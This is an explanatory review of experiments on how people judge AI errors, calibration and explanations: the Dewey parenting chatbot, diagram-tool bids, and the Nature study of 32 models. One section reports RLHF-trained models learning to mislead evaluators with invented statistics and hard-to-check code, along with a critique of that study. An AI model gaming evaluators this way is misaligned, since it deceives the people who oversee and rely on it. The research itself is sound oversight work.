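Dreyfuss and Raux used ChatGPT's actual answers, so its errors depended on the problem. Participants could read each problem before choosing who should solve it, and might have noticed, for instance, that the AI struggled with a certain type of geometry question. But each problem appeared only once, and the final choice was between humans and the AI for a whole color, so noticing this would have been of little use in that choice. The published results give the number of problems that participants delegated in each color, not whether they became better at picking the ones that ChatGPT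 would solve.

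## Reactions to strange errors and to errors on easy tasks

An AI that fails at something any adult could do may look worse than one that makes as many errors on hard tasks. Human projection would lead people to react this way. Dreyfuss and Raux found a small effect of this kind when they showed people a single failure by ChatGPT 3.5 on a mathematics question. They estimated that a failure on an easy question lowered forecasts for another question about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one did.

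In two further experiments, researchers compared people who had seen the same number of errors of different kinds.

### Two wrong answers to the same question

Dewey is a chatbot on ParentData.org, a website about pregnancy and parenting created by the economist Emily Oster. It chooses from a stock of short answers that a language model drew from the site's material and the site's staff checked. When a parent types a question, Dewey scores how similar the text is to each stored question, then shows the answer to the closest match if the score is high enough. When Dewey makes an error, it has therefore usually given a sound answer to a different question.

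Dreyfuss and Raux searched real conversations with Dewey from early 2024 for pairs in which two users had asked the same thing in different words and both had received a useless answer. They recruited parents and prospective parents, some to rate the usefulness of the answers from 1 to 5 and others to estimate the chance that a reasonable human would misunderstand the question as Dewey had. They kept five pairs in which both answers had the same median usefulness but raters thought a human would be more likely to make one of the misunderstandings.

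| What the users asked | Stranger error | More reasonable error | Median chance of a human making the error | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will my baby, who has COVID, be OK? | Age at which infants can have the vaccine | COVID during pregnancy | 10% and 20% | 1.76 and 2.00 |
| Which car seat is best? | Choosing a brand of baby food | Where in the car to install the seat | 0.5% and 13% | 1.24 and 1.41 |
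| How does COVID in pregnancy affect the baby? | Risks of birth at 37 weeks | COVID and fertility | 6% and 19% | 1.65 and 1.79 |
| Is chicken salad safe in pregnancy? | Chicken liver | Salad greens | 3% and 23% | 2.12 and 2.69 |
| How soon after a birth can you get pregnant? | Timing sex around ovulation | When to resume sex | 12% and 24.5% | 2.15 and 2.53 |

Even the "reasonable" errors are ones that few people would make, so the experiment compares strange errors with very strange ones.

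In August 2024, 905 parents and prospective parents each saw five conversations with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the same for everyone. The last two were errors; 451 people saw the more reasonable ones and 454 saw the stranger ones. After each conversation, participants estimated the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7.

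Belief and trust fell in both groups, but belief fell 80% more and trust fell 75% more in the group that saw the stranger errors. After the first error, that group rated Dewey's chance of success about 14 points lower than the other group did. After the second, the gap was about 17 points, calculated from the published regressions.

Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to more than 500 parenting articles. Of those who had seen the reasonable errors, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen the stranger ones. In the three weeks after the experiment, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6 people) asked Dewey a question. With one fewer user in the first group, this difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The choice of link is much firmer evidence because about 400 people chose Dewey.

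### Whether people noticed the more reasonable errors

Participants didn't know in advance which answers were errors. The people who rated usefulness were warned that some answers would look useful at a glance when they weren't, while participants in the main experiment were only told to read carefully. Dewey's more reasonable answer about chicken salad begins with "Absolutely" and then recommends washing leafy greens. A participant reading quickly could take this as a yes and count it as a success. An answer about baby food to a question about car seats is much harder to mistake for a success.

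In all five pairs, the more reasonable answer was also rated more useful, by 0.3 points on average. None of these differences was statistically significant, but only about 26 people rated each conversation, which is too few to detect small differences. Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for usefulness and still found the effect. The adjustment relies on the careful raters' scores, though, so it can't correct for participants who read less carefully.

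An earlier experiment shows how much noticing errors can matter. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) gave people 30 sentences in which shoppers described a jacket or a laptop, each labeled with one of the two products. Participants said whether each label was right and afterwards estimated how many had been right. Three of the groups, each with 45 people, saw 8 wrong labels, for a true accuracy of 73%, and differed only in where the errors fell.

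| Where the 8 errors fell | Estimated accuracy | Labels accepted among the 10 sentences of that type |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences, such as one that mentions pockets and a hood | 66% | 21% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 58% |
| Sentences that fit either product, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one" | 78% | 67% |

In each case only 2 of the 10 labels were right, so a person who caught every error would have accepted 20% of the labels. Participants caught almost all the errors on easy sentences but accepted more than half of the errors on ambiguous ones. Some said they had agreed with the label when unsure. Papenmeier and colleagues didn't tell participants who or what had chosen the labels, so the pattern may not depend on beliefs about AI. People may simply have counted the errors they noticed.

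The same thing could explain part of the difference between the two Dewey groups, but it is unclear how much, because participants didn't say whether they thought each answer was wrong.

### Errors on simple and complex diagrams

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, largely avoided this problem by giving participants a summary of the errors. They registered their hypotheses in advance and had 577 American adults judge an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions.

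Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork. For each one, they saw the instructions and a sketch of the intended diagram, bet on whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. The researchers controlled how many errors each participant saw (one, three or five) and whether these fell on the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

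Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. For each task, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price, wrote the instructions and used the tool. The best strategy was to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them, because their bid didn't affect the price.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. For a person who is indifferent to risk, bidding 27 cents for a possible 50 implies a 54% chance of success, and bidding 21 cents implies 42%. The tool's success rate in the demonstration fell much further, from 90% to 50%. Participants may have doubted their ability to write good instructions or wanted compensation for the effort, so the bids can't be read as pure forecasts of the tool's performance.

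People bid similar amounts whether they had seen errors on simple diagrams or on complex ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, and the gap was about 1 cent before rounding (p = 0.161). Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more. The gap was no larger among people who saw several errors than among those who saw one.

This isn't strong evidence that the kind of error doesn't matter, because the margin of error allows for a gap of up to about 3 cents, as much as two additional errors lowered the bids. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a gap of 5 cents, which is larger than the effects they measured.

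Some of the results do point the other way, but they are fragile:

- Participants answered general questions about AI before and after the experiment, such as whether it makes them more productive. Errors on simple diagrams lowered these ratings more, with a p-value of 0.036. That figure comes from a test in one direction only, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.07.
- People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones. The researchers found this in an exploratory analysis with 63 comparisons. They corrected for the number of comparisons, but the reported standard errors of 1 or 2 cents look small for such small groups, perhaps because the analysis treated each person's several bids as independent.
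- One registered test found that three errors on simple diagrams reduced bids at least as much as five on complex ones. But the test allowed a margin of 5 cents, and two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so it could easily come out this way even if difficulty had no effect.

Average bids can also hide what people learned. Someone who noticed that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid little for those and more for complex ones. The new tasks included two easier diagrams, two harder ones and four in between, so the low and high bids would roughly cancel out.

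### Why the two experiments may not conflict

The Dewey experiment appears to support human projection, and the diagram experiment may be compatible with it despite appearing to contradict it. Someone who judged the tool by the test-scoring formula from the previous section, in which the log-odds of success are ability minus difficulty, would react the same way to both kinds of error in the diagram experiment.

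Suppose a tool attempts an easy task of difficulty d₁ and a hard one of difficulty d₂, and solves only one of them. The probability that it solves only the hard one, divided by the probability that it solves only the easy one, is e^(d₁ − d₂), which doesn't depend on the tool's ability. Solving only the hard task is therefore rarer by the same factor for strong and weak tools, so it doesn't indicate whether a tool is strong or weak. Failing the easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing the hard one, but solving the hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than solving the easy one, and the two differences cancel.

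Everyone in the diagram experiment saw attempts at the same ten tasks, so a person who believed in a single scale of ability would care only about the number of errors. When Dreyfuss and Raux showed people ChatGPT's wrong answer to a single mathematics question, those people saw one failure and no successes. The Dewey participants all saw the same three good answers, and those who then saw the strange errors saw nothing impressive to offset them.

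Another explanation, from Anthis and colleagues, is that people will accept an unfamiliar pattern of errors if it is clear. Calculators do arithmetic better than any human and can't do anything else, but people rely on them without hesitation because they know what to expect. In the diagram experiment, the tasks appeared in rough order of complexity with the errors at one end, so both patterns were easy to spot. A parent can't tell which wordings will cause errors in Dewey's matching, so the errors may seem random. The researchers propose testing this explanation with errors that depend on something less obvious, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels.

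### Whether a strange error is a reason to stop using a tool

Giving up on a tool after a strange error is reasonable if tools that make such errors are wrong more often in general. Suppose half of all chatbots are right 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, and someone sees one error from a chatbot she knows nothing about. She should think it is probably one of the weaker ones, and give it a 57% chance of getting the next question right.

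Whether the error was strange should affect this forecast only if strange errors make up a larger share of one group's errors than the other's. If 60% of the weaker chatbots' errors are strange, compared with 20% of the stronger ones', she should forecast 53% after a strange error and 61% after an ordinary one. If the share is the same for both groups, she should forecast 57% after either kind of error. If the stronger chatbots make few errors and most of those are strange, a strange error would even be a slightly good sign.

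Neither experiment measured these shares, which would require data on many tools. A little evidence suggests that errors on easy questions are a weak clue to a language model's overall accuracy. In the *Nature* study of 32 models, GPT-4 was more accurate overall than its predecessor but showed no clear gain on easy items. A user who saw one error on an easy question could therefore have inferred little about which of the two she was using.

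The strange errors misled people about Dewey. Dreyfuss and Raux report that parents rated a large majority of its answers very useful. Two errors in five conversations already made Dewey look worse than this, so the larger fall in people's estimates after strange errors probably took them further from the truth. How far off they were depends on what counts as success. Dewey shows an answer to only about 80% of questions, and otherwise suggests other questions or replies that it has no answer. If those replies count as failures, it can't be right more than 80% of the time.

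Dreyfuss and Raux say projection is not always an error. Most users know little about how an AI works, so starting from what they know about people may be sensible. Judging the AI separately on each kind of task would eventually be more accurate but take much longer to learn.

Reasonable errors can also do more harm than strange ones. When asked how soon it is safe to get pregnant again, Dewey replied that there is no set waiting period for resuming sex. A parent in a hurry might mistake this for an answer to her question, whereas an answer about baby food brands would only waste a few seconds. Participants lost more trust in Dewey after strange errors, which are easier to catch, although users have more reason to worry about errors they might miss.

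These parents also lost little by giving up on Dewey, because the alternative was a free collection of articles from the same website. Dewey's answers were summaries of the site's material.

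## Recognizing wrong answers when checking a model's output

Misjudging which questions a model can answer does little harm if the user recognizes wrong answers. The *Nature* study of 32 models tested whether people recognize them in a second survey, S2. Zhou and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific and showed them items from the five benchmarks, each with a model's response. Participants marked each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant (one that doesn't answer the question), or said that they were unsure.

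### Where people caught the errors

The most dangerous mistake in such a survey is to mark a wrong answer as correct. Zhou and colleagues plotted how often this happened against perceived difficulty, leaving out avoidant responses. They were looking for a range of difficulty where the mistake was rare enough that users could rely on the model and their own checking. They found such a range only for easy additions and, more broadly, for anagrams. For the geography questions, science questions and text edits, people accepted wrong answers too often even when the items looked easy.

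How well people recognize wrong answers seems to depend on how much work it takes to check an answer compared with finding it. Few people can unscramble a 16-letter anagram, but most people can check whether a proposed solution is a word and uses the right letters. A short sum is easy to redo. Checking a 50-digit sum means redoing the whole addition, and one wrong digit in the middle is easy to miss.

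One of the text edits is to cut 15 minutes from each of two keynote talks in a conference schedule so that the day ends earlier. The closing remarks should move from 17:45 to 17:15. If the model moved everything after the first keynote by only 15 minutes, the closing remarks would be at 17:30 and the schedule would still look tidy. To notice the error, the checker has to remember that the second keynote also got shorter.

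The paper's main text shows the results as curves and gives no overall error rate. The news site Futurism reported that participants misjudged the answers 10% to 40% of the time. This range is hard to interpret because it doesn't separate accepting wrong answers from rejecting right ones. If a model is wrong on 20% of items, someone who approves every answer without reading it misjudges only 20% of them but catches no errors.

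Zhou and colleagues also report that people didn't reject answers more often as the items got harder, although the models made more errors on hard items. Suppose a model gets 10% of easy items and 60% of hard ones wrong, and people reject 15 of every 100 answers at both levels. Those 15 rejections could catch all 10 errors on the easy items but at most 15 of the 60 on the hard ones, so people would accept at least 45 wrong answers or mark them "unsure".

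In the paper's first survey, people could tell which questions were hard. Someone who used that knowledge when checking would be more suspicious of answers to hard questions, even if she couldn't find a specific mistake. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people don't do this enough and rely too much on the models.

Most participants weren't experts, so S2 probably overstates how often a chemist would accept a wrong answer about chemistry. Still, people often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know well. Participants could also choose "unsure", so they didn't have to accept an answer they couldn't judge.

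### From no answer to a wrong answer

Checking matters more for the newer models in the study because they give more plausible wrong answers. The raw models often produced text that didn't respond to the question, which a user can see at a glance. Shaped-up models (those trained further to follow instructions) did this much less. They got more items right, but they also gave plausible wrong answers on items where the raw models had given none.

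In the GPT family, avoidance fell steeply from the smallest GPT-3 to text-davinci-003, rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared with GPT-4. Avoidance also fell in the LLaMA models, but less. In the paired BLOOM and LLaMA models, further training reduced avoidance and increased wrong answers.

Zhou and colleagues measure the shift with the ratio

i / (a + i)

where i is the share of responses that are incorrect and a the share that are avoidant. It is the proportion of a model's failures that take the form of a wrong answer. The paper calls a high value "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. The table applies the ratio to four invented models that each answer 100 questions. The last column assumes that the user notices every avoidant response and accepts 40% of the wrong answers.

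| Model | Right | Avoidant | Wrong | i/(a + i) | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30 | 50 | 20 | 29% | 8 |
| Later | 60 | 5 | 35 | 88% | 14 |
| Later, but cautious | 60 | 30 | 10 | 25% | 4 |
| Very accurate | 95 | 1 | 4 | 80% | 1.6 |

The later model is twice as accurate as the early one, but its ratio is three times as high and its user believes almost twice as many wrong answers. The cautious model gives as many right answers as the later one, but its user accepts 4 wrong answers instead of 14. In practice, though, a model that declines more questions will also decline some it would have got right.

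The very accurate model gives only 4 wrong answers, yet its ratio is nearly as high as the later model's. The ratio describes what happens when a model fails, not how often it fails, so it can rise while the number of wrong answers falls. In the study, however, larger raw models had both a higher ratio and more wrong answers.

The early model's 50 avoidant responses aren't evidence of good judgement either, because many of the raw models' responses counted as avoidant only because the text went off topic. Zhou and colleagues find that shaped-up models more often avoid a question by stating that they don't know. This is an improvement, but it is inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall drop in avoidance.

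Avoidance is most useful when models decline the questions they are likely to get wrong, but in most cases it did not increase with difficulty. The last three GPT models avoided harder anagrams, geography questions and science questions somewhat more often, and a few LLaMA models did so for anagrams and science, but the correlations between difficulty and avoidance were weak.

Grading may explain part of this. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a paper in *Nature*, argues that grading models on accuracy encourages them to make plausible but false statements. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. A developer who wants a high score should therefore train a model to guess every time. If wrong answers lost points,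 guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above a threshold, like the one for delegating in the paper by Vafa and colleagues.

### Training on human approval

Training on human ratings may be another cause. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the language model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. If people rate some wrong answers highly, this process may favor answers that look right, whether or not they are.

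Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small open models from 2023 and 2024. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B to write Python programs for algorithm problems. They then applied RLHF to both models and had people check 250 items from each, before and after this training.

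For the passages, the researchers used two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments on this kind of question, and the other imitated the general preferences of users on ChatBotArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The researchers had too few human judgements of the programs, so they ran a pilot to see how people check code. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of the available tests. This reward correlated more strongly with the evaluators' judgements (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

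The evaluators were more skilled than the participants in S2. The 35 who checked answers about passages were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The 10 who checked programs were engineering and computer science students who knew Python. The researchers had hired 45 people for the passages and 20 for the programs, then dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a practice round. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements than for wrong ones. They had 3 minutes for each passage question and 10 minutes for each program, on which they could run their own tests. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

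| | Rise in approval | Misjudged answers, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from similar judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved the models' answers more often after RLHF, although the models were hardly more accurate. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random between the two options. This comparison is a little unfair to them, because the researchers counted "not sure" as rejecting the answer, which is a mistake whenever the answer is right.

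Between 71% and 90% of evaluators in each setup made more mistakes after RLHF, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. Evaluators also used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF, and took slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds against 540), so it didn't come from laziness either.

After RLHF, the model's wrong answers were harder to catch with the evaluators' usual checks. Before RLHF, the model might begin an argument by defending one option and end it by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and included invented statistics or quotations that seemed to support them. Its incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer functions, so evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on tests. In one example, a program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the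 benchmark's own tests. The program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for actual correctness and tested the resulting models on 160 of the items. The models became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less. This supports the idea that the flawed reward caused the problem. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the models after RLHF.

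The three-minute time limit probably matters a lot. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or about 3,700 words, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. An evaluator could therefore read about a fifth of the text and had to rely on the model's argument for the rest. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators with different skills might do better or worse, and that they tested only two kinds of task.

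### A dispute over the training

A more serious objection concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the passages to about 480 tokens before giving them to the model. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones had too little information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage, only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward persuasive arguments but couldn't distinguish true ones from false ones.

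A model in this position can't learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time. They then repeated the training for the general reward with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and instructions to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

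They also put the shortened passages back while keeping their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but unlike in their copy of the original setup, it didn't fall while the reward rose. The shortened passages therefore explain why the model learned so little, but the newer model or the step-by-step instructions must explain some of the difference. The researchers didn't have the computing budget to separate the effects of these two.

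According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators also can't check long documents. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper doesn't mention this. The omission matters because the paper presents its result as a product of ordinary training. Someone who reads only the paper would expect the same result from any chatbot trained with RLHF, but the experiment can't show that.

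The programming result is less clear. The software also cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this part or repeat any of the human evaluations.

Chandna and colleagues' criticism concerns how the models came to produce convincing wrong answers, and does not undermine the evidence on how evaluators judged those answers. Even before RLHF, careful and motivated people accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers. That is useful evidence about checking under time pressure, whatever caused the later increase. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly this experiment demonstrates it.

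### What later studies add

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes similar lapses in people who evaluated language models' answers over several rounds. They tended to skim or look for expected keywords, had trouble noticing contradictions, and filled in gaps in fluent answers themselves. The study attributes errors to the combination of the model's answer and the reader's shortcuts. Its findings are mainly qualitative, so they help explain how wrong answers go unnoticed but can't be compared with the 2024 percentages.

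Audits of chatbots count errors without testing whether users would notice them. In February 2025, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok medical questions on subjects such as cancer, vaccines and nutrition. The researchers judged half the answers "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Specialists can make this judgement because they already know the evidence, which patients usually don't. The people in S2 were closer to the patients' position.

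The evidence on whether newer models decline more of the questions they can't answer is thin and mixed. *ChatGPT and Other AI Chatbots’ Wrong Answers Rise to 35%* (Sultanli, 2025) reports an audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots questions based on false claims and found wrong answers in 35% of cases in 2025, up from 18% in 2024. The chatbots may have declined fewer questions or handled the same questions worse, and the percentages don't show which. The audit's questions are also unlike most of what people ask.

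The examples described earlier, which Zhou and colleagues picked from four 2024 models, can't give a rate either. All of these models are now at least a year old, and none of the later studies repeats S2 with newer models.

Better models should reduce the number of errors that users accept, even if people don't get better at checking. The number of wrong answers a person believes is the number she receives multiplied by the share she misses. If a model is right on 95 of 100 questions and its user misses every error, she believes 5 wrong answers, fewer than the 14 she would accept from the later model in the table, even though she would catch most of that model's errors. This assumes that she asks both models the same questions. If she gives the better model harder ones, she will also be less able to check its answers.

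## Confident wording and explanations as guides to correctness

People who can't check an answer may judge it by how confident it sounds, how long it is and whether its reasons make sense. The participants in S2, who often accepted wrong answers, probably relied on such cues. Other experiments have tested whether people can tell from an answer's text if it is right, and whether a model's explanation of one answer helps them predict the model's next answer.

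### The calibration gap

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns each option a probability, a measure of confidence that users don't usually see. It might give option C only 46% and then write a paragraph defending C without expressing any doubt, which could leave a reader 95% sure. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) use this invented example in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* to illustrate the "calibration gap", the difference between the calibration of people's confidence in a model's answers and that of the model's own confidence. They call the corresponding difference in discrimination the "discrimination gap".

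In their first experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions from MMLU. A third model answered trivia questions in a few words. The paper calls it GPT-4o, but the researchers used the smaller gpt-4o-mini.

For the exam questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose. For the trivia questions, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

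They measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the estimates into bands, find the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and average the differences. Suppose people give half of the answers 90% confidence and the model gets 60% of those right, while the other half get 60% confidence and the model gets 50% right. The differences are 30 and 10 points, so the error is 0.20.

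| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, and much worse than the models' own probabilities did. They were mostly overconfident on the exam questions. The calibration gap was much smaller on the trivia questions, partly because the model was underconfident there.

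The choice of questions makes people look more overconfident than they might be in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues wanted similar numbers of questions at each level of model confidence, so they included more questions that were difficult for the models. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. Someone who gave every answer an 85% chance of being right, which matches the model's accuracy on the larger sample, would appear 22 points overconfident in the experiment. The selection of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was right about half the time on both the full set of exam questions and the selected ones.

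Participants also answered the exam questions themselves after seeing the model's answer, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% judged GPT-3.5's answers about as well as those who rated it lower.

### Longer answers and hedged answers

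In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine versions of each explanation and showed them to 179 new participants. Each version began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and was written at one of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for the long versions, 34 for the short ones and 9 for those that gave only the answer and the level of confidence.

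For all three models, people trusted an answer less at each lower level of stated confidence. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of confidence. But the extra text didn't help them recognize errors. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the data favored no real difference between them.

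These AUCs are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording regardless of how confident the model was. "I am not sure" appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so it didn't help participants tell them apart.

The hedged versions differed from the confident ones in content as well as tone, because the researchers asked the models to explain why they were unsure. For example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. Asked to doubt this, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions. In a shorter version, it began by doubting its answer and ended by giving another one. Participants may have reacted to such arguments as well as to the words "not sure". A further experiment with 81 people instead had the models rewrite their original explanations in a more confident or less confident tone, and gave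 similar results.

### Predicting the next answer

Explanations might also help people predict a model's answers to other questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, use "counterfactual simulatability" to mean whether an explanation lets people correctly infer the model's answers to related questions, which they call "counterfactuals".

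Their main measure is precision:

precision = (1/|C\*|) · Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

C\* is the set of related questions to which the explanation implies an answer. For each question x′ in C\*, h(x′) is the answer a person infers from the explanation, o(x′) is the model's answer, and the term in brackets is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. If an explanation implies answers to six related questions and the model gives the expected answer to five, its precision is 83%. A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions in C\* are more varied.

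Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions from StrategyQA that take several facts to answer. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly isn't hard to find there.

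Chen and colleagues found that explanations people rated as more plausible were no better for this purpose. The correlation between plausibility and precision was about 0.01 to 0.02. The raters' agreement with one another was much higher (a correlation of about 0.38), so noise in their ratings can't account for the result.

A precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without them.

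### A small gain in accuracy and a large one in confidence

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared people's predictions of GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations. The 28 volunteers were all university students, and most used language models often. Each participant saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's yes or no, and a follow-up question, then guessed GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the second phase, they repeated the task but also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

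Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale where 3 means "moderately confident" and 4 means "confident". These ratings aren't probabilities, but if 1 meant 50% sure, 5 meant 100% sure, and the steps between them were equal, participants would have gone from 78% sure to 92% sure while being right less than two thirds of the time.

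Hong and Roth made the follow-up questions in seven ways. The last column of the table, calculated from the full set of questions, shows how often someone would be right by always predicting that the model will repeat its first answer.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation | Always predicting the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds facts to the question | 76% | 82% | 65% |
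| Replaces a key term ("car" with "sports car") | 76% | 80% | 60% |
| Changes a quantity ("all birds" to "some birds") | 82% | 84% | 60% |
| Changes a condition ("If there were…") | 36% | 40% | 47% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 48% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 48% |

The explanations helped most with small edits to the original question, which participants already predicted well. They helped little or not at all with questions written by language models. When the follow-up changed a condition, participants did worse than a coin flip in both phases. For example, GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars can't replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the follow-up asked whether they could if someone altered them to match a pin's size, shape and weight. GPT-4's explanation described how Oscars differ from pins, which doesn't show how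 it will answer once those differences are gone.

The differences between question types are too small to support firm conclusions. Hong and Roth report 100 questions of each type, but the published totals fit 50 of each type per phase, with 215 of 350 predictions right in the first phase and 222 in the second. If so, seven more predictions were right with the explanations, and the number right changed by no more than three for any type. If the phases were independent samples, chance would produce a difference this large more than half the time.

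The rise in confidence is much larger, but the explanations may not be the only cause. The phase without explanations always came first, so by the second phase participants had more practice and had already seen the questions. The written guidelines also describe the explanation as the model's reasoning for the *follow-up* question, although in the example shown to participants it was the reasoning for the first question. Participants who believed the guidelines therefore had good reason to be more confident.

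Participants' comments show how explanations could mislead. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded from it that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer.

The explanations affected language models in a similar way. Hong and Roth had GPT-4.1 predict GPT-4's answers, with the option of declining to guess. On the follow-ups written by GPT-4, step-by-step explanations raised the share of questions GPT-4.1 guessed on from 77% to 92%. Its guesses were right 86% of the time without explanations and 88% with them. The overall score, which counts a declined guess as wrong, rose from 66% to 81%, mostly because GPT-4.1 guessed more often.

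*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that explanations help predict a model's judgements. It tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read a short description of, for example, a patient who might have heart disease, made a yes/no judgement and explained it. Five other language models then predicted its judgement of a similar case that differed in at most two details. Explanations made these predictions between 3.8 and 10.8 points more accurate, depending on the model.

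Mayne and colleagues divide the gain in predictors' accuracy from seeing explanations by the largest gain possible. If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the result is 5/20, or 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The same calculation for Hong and Roth's participants gives 5%, but the two studies used different questions and models. People, whom Mayne and colleagues didn't test, may also use explanations less well than language models do.

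### Predicting what a model will say and whether it is right

Steyvers and colleagues asked people whether an answer was correct, while Hong and Roth asked participants what GPT-4 would answer and told them to ignore what they themselves thought was true. Someone who is good at one of these tasks isn't necessarily good at the other.

Suppose a model gets 76% of a set of yes/no questions right, and a user can predict all of its answers but doesn't know any of the correct ones. Her best forecast is still a 76% chance that the model is right on each question, which is no better than using the benchmark score alone. If she knows the correct answers, she can forecast every error, but then she doesn't need to ask the model.

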